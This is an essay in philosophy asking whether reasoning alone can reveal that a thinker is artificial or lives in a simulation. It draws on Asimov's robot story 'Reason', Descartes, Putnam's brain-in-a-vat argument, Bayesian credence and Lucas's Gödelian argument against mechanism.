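# Can reasoning alone show that a mind is artificial or that its world is a simulation?

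## The two questions and what reasoning alone can mean

Most people assume that nobody built them and that no computer is producing the world around them. Philosophers ask whether a thinker could show either belief to be true or false by reasoning alone, or whether both depend on evidence. The problem descends from René Descartes's seventeenth-century worry about a supremely cunning deceiver and from the medieval attempt to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone.

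Isaac Asimov explored the problem in "Reason", a short story published in a magazine in 1941 and again in his book *I, Robot* (1950). Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. They have assembled a robot, QT-1 or "Cutie", from parts shipped to the station, but Cutie does not believe them when they say so. After two days of introspection, it concludes from its own thinking that it exists, and then considers what made it. The engineers are soft, burn food inefficiently and fall unconscious at regular intervals, whereas Cutie is strong metal, runs directly on electricity and never sleeps. Cutie calls it self-evident that no being can create another superior to itself, so it concludes that the engineers cannot have made it. It reasons that its maker must be more powerful than it is and that the only candidate on the station is the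 energy converter, which it then serves as "the Master".

Evidence does not change Cutie's mind. When the engineers assemble a second robot in front of it, Cutie replies that they have only joined parts the Master created. It says the books in the library also come from the Master, who meant them for humans. Powell blames the method, saying that "coldly logical reason" can prove anything "if you pick the proper postulates". He has a point, though Cutie relies less on pure reason than either of them thinks. Cutie boasts of deducing truth from a priori causes, but most of its premises are things it has seen, such as Donovan's sandwich. Only the principle about superior beings does not come from observation, and it is false within the story.

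Cutie is right that someone made it, but wrong about who did and about what lies outside the station. It takes the night sky for a black material just beyond the glass and denies that Earth exists. These mistakes don't harm its work. When an electron storm threatens to throw the energy beam out of focus and burn part of the Earth, Cutie holds the beam steady, believing that it is merely keeping the dials at equilibrium. Powell has to admit that he and Donovan only ever followed dials and graphs too.

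### Four cases

A thinker can be wrong about its own origin, about its world, or about both. An artificial mind is one that someone made on purpose, whatever it consists of. A simulated world is one whose objects and events come from a computation running in another world. Whether a mind is artificial and whether its world is simulated are independent questions, as four cases show.

| Case | Did someone make this mind on purpose? | Does a computation produce its surroundings? |
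|---|---|---|
| An ordinary human in an ordinary world | No | No |
| A robot in the real world, such as Cutie | Yes | No |
| A biological brain, born in the usual way, that receives all its sights and sounds from a simulation | No | Yes |
| A sim, meaning a thinker that is itself part of a simulation | Usually | Yes |

*Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from the philosopher David Chalmers' book *Reality+* (2022), uses the film *The Matrix* to illustrate the lower half of the table. Chalmers calls Neo a biosim because his body lies in a pod while a computer sends input to his brain. Agent Smith is a "pure sim" because he has no body outside the simulation.

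The table includes the word "usually" because someone could start a simulated universe from simple physical laws and never intend, or even notice, the minds that evolved in it. Those minds would be sims, but nobody would have made them on purpose, so an argument that the world is a simulation does not automatically show that the people in it are artificial. Likewise, an argument that a thinker is biological does not show that its world is real, because the brain in the pod is biological too.

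### Why present thoughts may not reveal an origin

Whether something is artificial depends on how it came to exist. A thought experiment in Donald Davidson's essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) illustrates this, though he used it for another purpose. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Nobody made Swampman, so he is not artificial. If engineers built the same body on purpose, molecule for molecule, their copy would be artificial. The two bodies would share every present physical feature, including their brain states, and differ only in their history.

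Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts, because he held that words and thoughts get their meaning partly from the circumstances in which a speaker learned them, and Swampman never learned anything. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* opens with an informal survey in which colleagues found it wildly implausible that Swampman's mental states have no content. More important for the question of origin, Davidson allowed in a footnote that a thing of accidental or artificial origin could think, given time to build up a history of dealings with the world. After ten years, Swampman and the engineers' copy should both qualify as thinkers by his standard. Both would still seem to remember Davidson's childhood, and nothing in their thoughts need reveal whether lightning or engineers made them.

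A robot that examines its own body to find out whether it is artificial is using evidence, not reasoning alone. In Weiner's *How Do We Know That We Aren't Actually Robots?*, a magazine piece that put the question to several people, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling says an intelligent robot would notice within two minutes that it has no pulse, no parents and no need to breathe. The philosopher Evan Selinger, in the same piece, thinks that introspection cannot answer the question and that a very advanced race might build robots with an anatomy good enough to fool medical scanners. Sterling would not call such a thing a robot, since for him living human flesh rules that out. They disagree partly about what the word "robot" means. Anyone who is asking about origin will count a body of flesh that engineers grew to order as artificial, so a pulse is at most some evidence of a natural origin.

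### A priori and empirical

Cutie's phrase "a priori" is a technical term. Bruce Russell, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, explains that a person has a priori justification for a claim when the reasons for it come from merely understanding it or thinking about it. Empirical justification needs something more, such as observation. In one of his examples, thinking is enough to justify "green is a color", but someone has to look to find out that grass is green. A person may well need experience to acquire the concept of green, but that experience isn't evidence that green is a color. It only makes the thought possible.

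Russell counts introspection as a form of experience. On that view, "I am thinking" is empirical, so Cutie's argument relies on experience from its first step. Philosophers who argue about simulation and artificial minds mostly use introspection anyway. In practice, they use "reasoning alone" to mean whatever a thinker could work out without its senses, from logic, concepts, and what it notices about its own present mind. This looser standard gives the thinker more material, so if it fails to settle what the thinker is, the strict standard will fail as well.

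Russell's example "I am here now" may be a truth that someone can know a priori even though it could have been false. Anyone who says it is right, wherever they are. A sim can be as sure of it as a human can, but neither learns from it where "here" is.

A priori justification is also fallible. Russell suggests that Immanuel Kant may have been justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events are random. Even someone who has carefully proved a theorem can lose their justification for believing it if they get good evidence that they have gone mad. So Cutie's claim that its principle is self-evident should settle much less than Cutie supposes.

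### From concepts to what exists

To prove that I am artificial, I would have to prove that a maker existed, and to prove that my world is simulated, I would have to prove that a computer exists outside it. The best-known attempt to prove that something exists by reasoning alone is the ontological argument for God. Oppy, Rasmussen and Schmid, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, describe such arguments as starting from premises that supposedly don't depend on observation of the world.

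Anselm of Canterbury produced the first of them in the eleventh century. In Anselm's *Proslogium*, God is the being "than which nothing greater can be conceived". Even a fool who denies God understands these words, so the being exists at least in his understanding, much as a picture exists in a painter's mind before he paints it. Suppose that it exists only there. One can then conceive of it as existing in reality too, which would be greater. But that means conceiving of something greater than the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and this is a contradiction. So the being exists in reality. (Anselm also thought it absurd for a creature to rise above its creator. This sounds like Cutie's principle, though Anselm had in mind a creature that could conceive of something better than God, and Cutie was comparing fuel and endurance.)

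David Hume gave a general reason to think that no such proof can work. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Cleanthes is answering a different argument, that the chain of causes must rest on something that exists necessarily, but his reply also applies to Anselm's. He argues that to demonstrate a claim is to show that its denial contains a contradiction, and that nothing we can distinctly conceive contains one. Whatever we can conceive as existing, we can also conceive as not existing, so no one can demonstrate that anything exists. The same reasoning applies to makers and computers. I can conceive of an engineer who designed me, and I can conceive that no such person ever existed, so by Hume's standard I can demonstrate neither.

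The step about conceiving is the vulnerable one, because people sometimes seem to conceive of things that turn out to be contradictory. For example, someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof can suppose that there is a largest prime number. A philosopher who hopes to prove a priori that she is not in a simulation can therefore accept Hume's account of demonstration and maintain that the simulated alternative is contradictory, but she must then show what the contradiction is.

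Kant objects in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that being is not a "real predicate". Calling a thing round or omnipotent can add to the concept of it, but saying that it exists does not. The concept of a hundred dollars is the same whether the dollars are real or merely possible. Real dollars make a person richer, but nobody can get them by adding to the concept. Kant holds that, whatever a concept contains, we have to go beyond it to find out whether anything matches it.

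Scholars still disagree about how much Kant refuted. Proops (2013) argues that the point about real predicates works, but that Kant aimed it only at Leibniz's version of the argument. Bertrand Russell remarked, in a line that Oppy, Rasmussen and Schmid repeat, that it is easier to feel sure that ontological arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Still, Kant's demand to go beyond the concept carries over well to the question of whether a mind is artificial. A thinker can find out what it would take to be a human being by analysing the concept, but not whether the thinker is one.

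### What "I think, therefore I am" delivers

A thinker does seem able to establish one existence claim, that they themselves exist, without observing anything. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes imagines a supremely powerful and cunning demon who devotes all his effort to deceiving him. The sky, the earth and his own body might all be illusions. But the demon cannot deceive someone who does not exist, so "I am, I exist" is true each time Descartes says or thinks it. The more famous wording, "I think, therefore I am", comes from his other books.

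Hume need not object, because the claim rests on the fact that some thinking is going on, not on a concept. Descartes's existence is also not a necessary truth, since he might never have been born. But he cannot think that he exists and be wrong.

Very little follows from "I exist". In the next paragraph Descartes says that he does not yet know clearly *what* he is. The reasoning still holds if a computer replaces the demon. It is sound for the human, Cutie, the brain in the pod and, if sims can think, the sim. A thinker who has established only "I exist" has therefore ruled out none of the four cases. Cutie began from the same certainty as Descartes and went wrong only afterwards.

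### Proof, knowledge and high credence

"Can anyone tell?" has at least three readings, involving proof, knowledge and credence, and people often confuse them. A proof shows that a claim must be true if the premises are. Knowledge usually requires less, since people know where they live without being able to prove it. Credence is degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and it can be very high without knowledge. In the standard example, the holder of a losing ticket in a huge lottery correctly believes, with excellent reason, that it will lose. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the a priori notes that many philosophers nevertheless deny that the holder *knows* this.

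Chalmers uses a zoo to make a similar point in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). In his example, 90% of the animals shown as zebras are flawless holograms, and a visitor who is aware of this is looking at a real one. Chalmers says the visitor does not know that it is real and should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. His full argument that we cannot know we are not in a simulation has the same structure. It requires a reason to take the possibility seriously, and he gets one from Nick Bostrom's argument that there may be very many simulated people.

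It is also hard to prove that the world is a simulation. In the *Reality+* excerpt, Chalmers imagines simulators who lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turn it upside down, or who show people the simulation's source code. Even this would not be proof, because a wizard or a drug might account for all of it. Chalmers says he would probably be convinced anyway, which seems sensible.

### The duplicate argument

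The case against settling these matters by reasoning is short, and it is easiest to follow in the first person.

1. An artificial or simulated duplicate of me is possible.
2. It would think my thoughts and reason as I do.
3. Reasoning that gives the same answer in both cases establishes it in neither.

Reasoning alone cannot tell me what I am, because any argument that leads me to conclude "I am an ordinary human" also leads my duplicate, by the same steps, to the same conclusion, which is false in its case.

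The two questions call for different duplicates. A brain in a pod is enough to raise doubt about my world. Chalmers prefers this version in the *Reality+* excerpt because it avoids the dispute over whether a simulated brain could be conscious. The duplicate has an ordinary brain in the same state as mine, and things look and feel the same to it as they do to me. To raise doubt about my origin, the duplicate must be something somebody made, like the engineers' copy of Davidson. That version depends more on the second premise. If Davidson is right, a newly built copy does not think my thoughts, because it has no thoughts yet. Hilary Putnam relied on a related link between meaning and history when he argued that he could not be a brain in a vat.

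The third premise is plausible only for answers that are true of me or my duplicate but not both, such as "nobody made me". We both conclude "2 + 2 = 4" and "I exist", and we are both right, so our agreement does not undermine those answers. Even with this restriction, the premise is open to dispute, since one could hold that the thinker in the good case knows something that the thinker in the bad case only seems to know.

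The word "possible" in the first premise is also ambiguous. If it means only that the description of the duplicate contains no contradiction, the argument challenges proof but has no bearing on probability, because being able to conceive of a duplicate gives me no reason to think I am likely to be one.

### Bayes' rule and a likelihood ratio of 1

For credence the relevant tool is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two rival hypotheses. In its odds form it reads:

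odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose a hotel has 100 guests, 20 of them are robots who believe they are human, and every guest knows these numbers. With no other evidence, a guest's odds of being a robot are 1 to 4, which is a credence of 20%. The guest then walks through a scanner that beeps for 80% of robots and 10% of humans, and it beeps. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the guest's credence rises to about 67%. Counting guests gives the same result, because the scanner beeps for 16 of the robots and 8 of the humans.

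Another guest reflects instead of using the scanner, and thinks, "I remember my childhood, and I feel human." If every robot in the hotel has the same thought, its probability is 1 on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the guest is no more or less likely to be human than before. Reflection would be just as useless in a hotel with one robot among a million guests, but the guests there would have little reason to worry. How much reason a guest has to worry depends on the prior odds, which this kind of reflection does not supply.

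The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only because the robots' thoughts match the humans'. Suppose instead that every human guest sometimes wonders whether she is a robot, but only half of the robots do. Then a guest who catches herself wondering has some evidence that she is human. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the odds that she is a robot fall to 1 to 8, and her credence drops from 20% to about 11%. But she can use this evidence only if she knows what share of the robots wonder, and someone would have to ask the robots to find that out.

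## Arguments from the meaning of words

The duplicate argument assumes that a simulated or artificial duplicate of me would think my thoughts. Some philosophers deny this because they hold that what a thinker's words and thoughts refer to depends on what the thinker has had contact with. On their view, a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat cannot think what I think, even if it matches mine cell for cell. If they are right, I can learn more about my situation by reflecting than the guests in the robot hotel could about theirs. If no lifelong brain in a vat can even wonder whether it is a brain in a vat, then anyone who wonders this is not a lifelong brain in a vat.

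### Twin Earth

Much of the support for this view, content externalism, comes from a thought experiment Putnam set out in 1975. Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. Toscar lives on Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different molecular structure, which Putnam labels XYZ. The two men match in every internal state, setting aside the water in their bodies. Yet when Oscar points at a glass and says "That is water", he is right only if the glass contains H2O, and when Toscar says the same words, he is right only if it contains XYZ. Putnam thought this was already true in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry.

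Gary Ebbs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* (2025), defines content externalism as the view that a person's inner states do not by themselves determine what the person believes. Inner states here are states of the brain and body that one can describe without mentioning anything outside the skin. Twin Earth is a case about words, but it extends easily to thoughts. If we take a tree expert at his word when he says that there are elms in Bloomington, we also take him to *think* this. So if Oscar and Toscar mean different things by "water", they also think different things when each thinks that water is wet.

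Putnam concluded that nobody can refer to a kind of thing, such as trees, without some causal contact with it or with things in terms of which they could describe it. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited* (2022), stress that this condition is weak, since it makes contact necessary for reference without specifying what else reference requires. The contact can also be indirect, through other speakers, living or dead, which is how people today can refer to dodos.

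### Putnam's argument step by step

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines a brain that has been in a vat all its life. Such stories usually include a mad scientist, but here the machinery that stimulates the brain came into existence by cosmic coincidence, so the brain could not have picked up its words from anyone outside. It has never had any contact with a tree either, so its word "tree" does not refer to trees. Putnam suggests that the word might refer to trees "in the image", to the electrical impulses that cause tree experiences, or to the features of the program that cause those impulses.

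Anthony Brueckner's reconstruction, which Ebbs sets out in full, uses the last of these options. Let "BIV" stand for a lifelong brain in a vat of Putnam's kind, and "vat-English" for its language. Let "brain*" stand for the program feature that gives a BIV its experiences of brains, and "vat*" for the one that gives it its experiences of vats. The argument then runs:

1. Either I am a BIV and speak vat-English, or I am not a BIV and speak English.
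2. If I am a BIV, my sentence "I am a BIV" is true only if I am a brain* in a vat*.
3. If I am a BIV, I am not a brain* in a vat*. (I am a lump of tissue, not a feature of a program.)
4. So if I am a BIV, my sentence "I am a BIV" is not true.
5. If I am not a BIV, my sentence "I am a BIV" is true only if I am a BIV.
6. So if I am not a BIV, the sentence is not true in that case either.
7. So my sentence "I am a BIV" is not true.
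8. If that sentence is not true, then its denial is.
9. So my sentence "I am not a BIV" is true.

Putnam compares "I am a brain in a vat" to "I do not exist". Both statements are self-refuting when someone says them, but it takes longer to see why with the first.

Brueckner noticed that the argument is missing a step. Line 9 is about a sentence, but I wanted to know whether I am a BIV. For that I also need the premise that my sentence "I am not a BIV" is true if and only if I am not a BIV. Philosophers call this kind of premise disquotation, because it removes the quotation marks. It is normally too obvious to mention, but Brueckner objected in 1986 that someone who does not yet know whether they are a BIV is not entitled to assume it. For all they know, they speak vat-English, and their sentence is true because they are not a brain* in a vat*. In that case it would be true even though they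 are a BIV.

### Which fact makes the sentence true

David Christensen replied in 1993 that disquotation works in both English and vat-English, and that a speaker can use it without knowing which of them she is speaking. This seems right, since a child who has never heard of the English language can still tell you that "dog" means dogs. Ludwig (1992) reports in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that many critics thought that if Putnam's argument succeeded, we could not know what our own words mean, but denies that this follows.

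A short argument uses disquotation, the principle that my word "brain" refers to brains. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains. But it does, so I am not a brain in a vat.

Thorpe and Wright give the best recent defence of this reasoning. They accept that a BIV could go through the same words in the same order. But its words, if they mean anything, are about other things, so it has not used my argument to reach a conclusion that is false in its case. They dismiss the worry that I may not know what I have proved. To state it, I would have to say something like "perhaps I have shown only that I am not a brain* in a vat*, and I am a BIV all the same", and a BIV could not think that. A sceptic faces a similar problem, because I can understand the scenario only if I am not in it, and a scenario I don't understand gives me nothing to worry about.

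The premise that my word "brain" refers to brains is hard to dispute. The other premise, that my word "brain" does not refer to brains if I am a brain in a vat, is easier to challenge. Ebbs points out that if I set aside everything I have learned and rely on disquotation alone, I should say that my word "brain" refers to brains even if I am a brain in a vat, which contradicts that premise.

*Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (Chalmers, 2018) helps explain the trouble by distinguishing what a word means on some other planet from what I should say if that planet turns out to be mine. If chemists announced that the liquid in our lakes had been XYZ rather than H2O all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ, and hardly anyone would say that there had never been any water. Similarly, if I turn out to be a brain in a vat, then the things I have always called brains are pieces of a program,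 and "brain" is my word for them. I would be right to say "I am not a brain in a vat" even though I would still be floating in a tank.

Thorpe and Wright could answer that I have just used English to describe a predicament that its victim could not describe. Thomas Nagel has a reply that avoids naming brains or vats. His sceptic says, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am." On this bare description, some facts matter enormously to us, but our situation prevents us from referring to the things they involve. Thorpe and Wright concede that such a description may survive Putnam's argument. Ebbs argues that an externalist can make no sense of it. Learning Danish might give me new concepts, but Danes live among the same things as I do. He thinks the causal constraint leaves us unable to make sense of thoughts about things wholly unconnected with anything we can locate in space and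 time. Nagel's position seems stronger, because a brain in a vat that had the few general concepts the description needs could truthfully say the same about itself.

Putnam called his reasoning "neither 'empirical' nor 'a priori'" and thought it had elements of both. Aristotle believed that the brain cools the blood, and people had to discover that it is the centre of the nervous system before anyone could imagine a brain having experiences in a vat. Ebbs defends this partly empirical form of the argument, starting from our ordinary beliefs about brains and about how people use words. This form is more secure because its first premise can rest on evidence. For the same reason, it can't show that reasoning *alone* tells me I am not a BIV.

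### Learning about water from an armchair

Michael McKinsey raised a different problem in 1991. If externalism is true and I know my own thoughts without investigation, I seem able to learn about the outside world without investigation too. Thorpe and Wright give a version that parallels Putnam's argument. If nobody in my speech community had ever had contact with water, I would not have the concept of water. I do have that concept, so somebody in my speech community has had contact with water. The first premise comes from philosophy and the second from introspection, but the conclusion is a historical fact. Sarah Sawyer accepted the conclusion in 1998, though she later granted that it looks like an implausibly quick answer to scepticism. McKinsey instead gave up externalism about thoughts.

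Other externalists have tried to block the inference. Tyler Burge argued that a community on a planet without water could still acquire the concept of water by theorising about how hydrogen and oxygen would combine. So having the concept does not guarantee that there is any water, and the first premise is false as it stands.

Another reply grants both premises but denies that they give anyone a reason to believe the conclusion. Thorpe and Wright imagine a zoologist with malaria who sees, or seems to see, a jaguar and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen!" On one theory, a thought about *that cat* requires a cat to be there. But she can't use the thought to rule out hallucination, because once she takes that possibility seriously, she no longer has good reason to think that her thought was about any cat. The water argument fails in the same way if we suspect that all our apparent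 contact with water has been an illusion, because the word "water" may then express no concept.

Putnam's argument looks very similar, so it may share the fault. Thorpe and Wright think it does not, because the sceptic has not questioned whether I have definite thoughts. A brain in a vat (BIV) has thoughts too, though different ones, so I can wonder whether I am a BIV without doubting that my words mean something. They conclude that the charge of begging the question is "not proven". They admit that the answer depends on what a BIV can think, and that nobody has worked out an externalist theory that would settle this.

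Putnam's argument could well fail if the word "brain", as used by a brain in a vat (BIV), refers to nothing. In his 2018 paper, Chalmers points out that a word can have a cause and still refer to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. A real chemical process caused them to use the word, but there was no phlogiston. If a BIV's word "brain" is like that, then when I wonder whether I am a BIV, I am wondering whether my own word "brain" refers to anything, so I can't assume that it refers to brains. Line 8 of Brueckner's version also fails, because if a sentence has no content, its denial has none either.

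### A brain that moved last night

Even if every step of the argument works, it applies only to a brain that has always been in a vat. Suppose that scientists removed my brain from my skull last night and connected it to a computer that continues my experiences without interruption. I learned the words "brain" and "vat" in the ordinary way, and they still mean what they meant yesterday, so if I now think "I am a brain in a vat", I am right.

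Thorpe and Wright answer this case with evidence. Last week, nobody was close to being able to take a brain out of a body without wrecking it. The story about last night gives me no reason to doubt what I knew last week, so I can use that knowledge to dismiss the story. I could not do the same if the story were that I had always been in a vat, because then I would never have learned anything about surgery. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, similarly uses externalism against the standard vat case and the best explanation of our experience against the recent one.

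This may be a good answer to scepticism, but it relies on facts about medicine. Thorpe and Wright also describe a harder case, where the operation happened a few years ago. That is too recent for my words to have changed their meaning, but long enough ago for the computer to have supplied all my beliefs about what surgeons can do. They don't claim to answer it.

### What a sim means by "computer"

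The argument about a lifelong sim depends on what it means by "computer". The sim may have a computer on its desk, and both computer and desk are produced by a computation running on a machine in another world, the outer machine. If "computer" works as "water" does, the sim's word refers only to things like the one on its desk. So when it says "I am in a computer simulation", it means that a machine of that sort is producing its world. This is false, because its world is produced by the outer machine, for which it has no word.

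Chalmers, in his lecture slides *The Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, denies that "computer" works like this. He calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if two duplicates could both use it competently and refer to different things. "Water" and "brain" are Twin-Earthable, but it is much harder to build a Twin Earth for "zero", "and", "deceive" or "computer". We call a liquid water because of what it is made of, whereas a computer can be made of brass gears or silicon as long as it computes. A schoolchild who uses "computer" to mean whatever her teacher means by it could refer to something else if the teacher does, but Chalmers sets such uses aside because people can also use the word without deferring to anyone. On this view, the sim's word "computer" also covers the machine running the simulation, so when the sim says "I am in a computer simulation", the sentence is true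 and the sim understands it.

This is more convincing than the alternative, and an externalist can accept much of it. Putnam allowed people to refer to things they can describe in terms of what they have encountered. A sim could write its own simulation, notice how the machine on its desk is related to the simulated creatures, and ask whether anything is related to the sim in the same way. It could ask this without any contact with the machine running its world.

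Chalmers also finds what he calls a "smallish hole" in the original argument. If a brain in a vat is itself inside a simulation, then it and the brains it seems to see are all computational, and arguably belong to a single kind. If they do, its word "brain" refers to things like itself, and it is right when it says "I am a brain in a vat."

Abraham Lim, in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation* (2022), argues that Chalmers has missed the point because the crucial word need not be "simulation". If a sim's word "brain" does not refer to brains and mine does, then I am not a sim, whatever either of us means by "simulation". This argument has the same weakness as before. If I turn out to have been a sim all along, then brains were always computational, and my word "brain" referred to them. Chalmers, who holds that simulated objects are real, would say this.

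### Lim's case against Bostrom

Lim mainly argues against Bostrom, who suggests that people in the far future might run a great many simulations of their ancestors. Lim calls this the Easy simulation because he thinks it is easy to refute. One of his reasons is that only unsimulated beings can have descendants, so nobody can coherently think that their own descendants are simulating them. This objection is mostly about wording, because a simulated being can say instead that some civilisation is simulating people like that civilisation's earlier members. Bostrom himself later put it more generally.

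In the remaining case, which Lim calls the Hard simulation, a civilisation runs the simulation using physical laws that the sims do not know, and no sim has ever noticed any influence from outside. Lim accepts that Putnam's argument does not work here as it stands, because there are people outside the simulation who have encountered real brains and could secretly arrange for a sim's words to mean what theirs mean.

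So Lim supposes that they have done this for a sim called Simon, who wonders whether he is in the Hard simulation. Simon remembers a biology class in which his teacher showed the students a donated brain. If he is a sim, he reasons, neither he nor his teacher has ever met a brain. His effort to understand the lesson taught him nothing about brains, and he understands the word only because of what the simulators did. So his reason plays no part in his use of the word "brain". But he used that word to think this thought, so his reason plays no part in the thought either. Lim concludes that the position is incoherent, and that anyone in the Hard simulation must reject the idea that they are in it. So if I suppose that I am in it, I must also concede that I am not. I cannot coherently hold both, so I am not in it.

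The argument fails in at least two places. First, Simon can reason with a word whose reference he did not work out for himself. Oscar did so with "water" in 1750, and content externalism implies that people do it all the time. Second, and more seriously, Simon is in the simulation, and Lim stipulates that his words mean what ours mean, so Simon is wrong when he follows the reasoning and concludes that he is not in the Hard simulation. By letting the simulators fix what Simon's words mean, Lim restores the premise that Putnam removed from the duplicate argument. Lim does notice that the last step resembles Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it" that are often true even though nobody can sensibly assert them.

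Lim extends the argument to a simulation whose makers will one day reveal themselves. Bostrom had suggested that the makers might open a window in front of people with a message saying that they live in a computer simulation. According to Lim, we cannot be in that simulation either, because until the window opens we are no better placed than Simon. If Lim is right, reflecting on the word "brain" is enough to show that no such message will ever arrive, which is McKinsey's problem again, this time with a claim about the future.

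### Why a robot gets no help

None of this bears on whether someone made me. A robot that has worked for several years in a real factory has handled pumps and screwdrivers and watched people build things, so its word "artificial" refers to the same things as ours, including the robot itself. To copy Putnam's argument, it would need the false premise "If I am artificial, my word 'artificial' does not refer to artificial things". The robot can correctly think that it is artificial, but it can also mistakenly think that it is not. A human who reasons in the same words learns nothing about her own origin, because the robot means the same things by them.

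A robot switched on a minute ago is a harder case. Davidson would say that, like Swampman, it has no thoughts yet. A thinker who agreed with him might argue, "I am thinking, so nobody built me a minute ago." This would rule out only very recent manufacture. It might not rule out even that if, as Thorpe and Wright allow, a speaker's contact with things can come through the community that gave her the words. If English-speaking engineers supply a robot's vocabulary, the robot may mean what they mean by "pump" before it has seen one.

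Externalism also makes it harder to infer a thing's origin from the name of its kind. Ebbs notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Putnam thought we could make sense of discovering that cats are automata. The word "cat" would still apply to the creatures we have always called cats. Putnam also thought we could make sense of discovering that pencils are not artefacts. "Human being" seems to work the same way. If we discovered that engineers had designed the first people, we would still be human beings. So even if I could know by reasoning alone that I am human, I would not thereby know that nobody made us.

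## What logic lets a machine know about itself

The duplicate argument needs a duplicate that reasons exactly as I do. If no machine could do all the mathematics that a human mind can do, then no machine could be such a duplicate. I could then learn through reasoning alone that I am not a machine, by proving things that a machine could not. Some philosophers and scientists have thought that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 make this possible. Most logicians disagree, and in working out why, they have obtained exact results about what a machine could know about itself. "Machine" here means a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with unlimited time and memory.

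### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, all precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A computer can therefore list everything the system proves, and logicians treat formal systems and Turing machines as interchangeable. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allow proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false sentences.

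Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption. The arithmetic condition is necessary because a system for addition alone can settle every question in its own language, as Cheng (2019) points out in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*.

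Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about what a system proves becomes a claim of arithmetic. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. Suppose F did prove G. Because F can check proofs, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to denying G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

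The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) describes how second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on. No system in this sequence can prove its own consistency.

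### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) tried to use the first theorem to prove that no machine can fully model the mind. He argued that a machine that models the mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic. Because it works by definite rules, it corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. But we, standing outside the system, can see that this sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the mind can do something the machine cannot, and that the same is true of any other machine anyone proposes.

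One could add the missing sentence to the machine, but Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. One could even add a routine that keeps supplying Gödel sentences forever, but that routine is also a definite rule, and the enlarged system still has its own Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had already objected that defeating one machine is a petty triumph, since nobody defeats all machines at once. Lucas thinks he doesn't have to defeat them all at once, and compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one particular machine as the model of the mind and Lucas then finds something that machine cannot do.

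The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose defended essentially the same argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If it worked, I could rule out being a sim that runs on an ordinary computer, though not being a brain in a pod. (Some physicists also use incompleteness to argue against a simulated universe, but their argument is about physical laws.)

### The missing premise

Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this conditional too, so proving it gives the mathematician no advantage over the machine. To gain one, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, as Lucas admits.

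This is easy to overlook because the standard examples are systems like Peano arithmetic, whose axioms people chose because they seemed obviously true. A machine that matched a human mathematician would be very different. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers 1995), a review of Penrose's second book on the subject, suggests that it might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. It would have no short list of axioms, and I could examine the program for years without knowing whether it would ever contradict itself.

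Much simpler machines can be just as hard to judge. Koellner considers Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture connected with the distribution of the primes. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number has a certain property that a computer can check. If it were false, some number would lack the property, Peano arithmetic could prove this, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. The system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent, even when reasoning from outside it.

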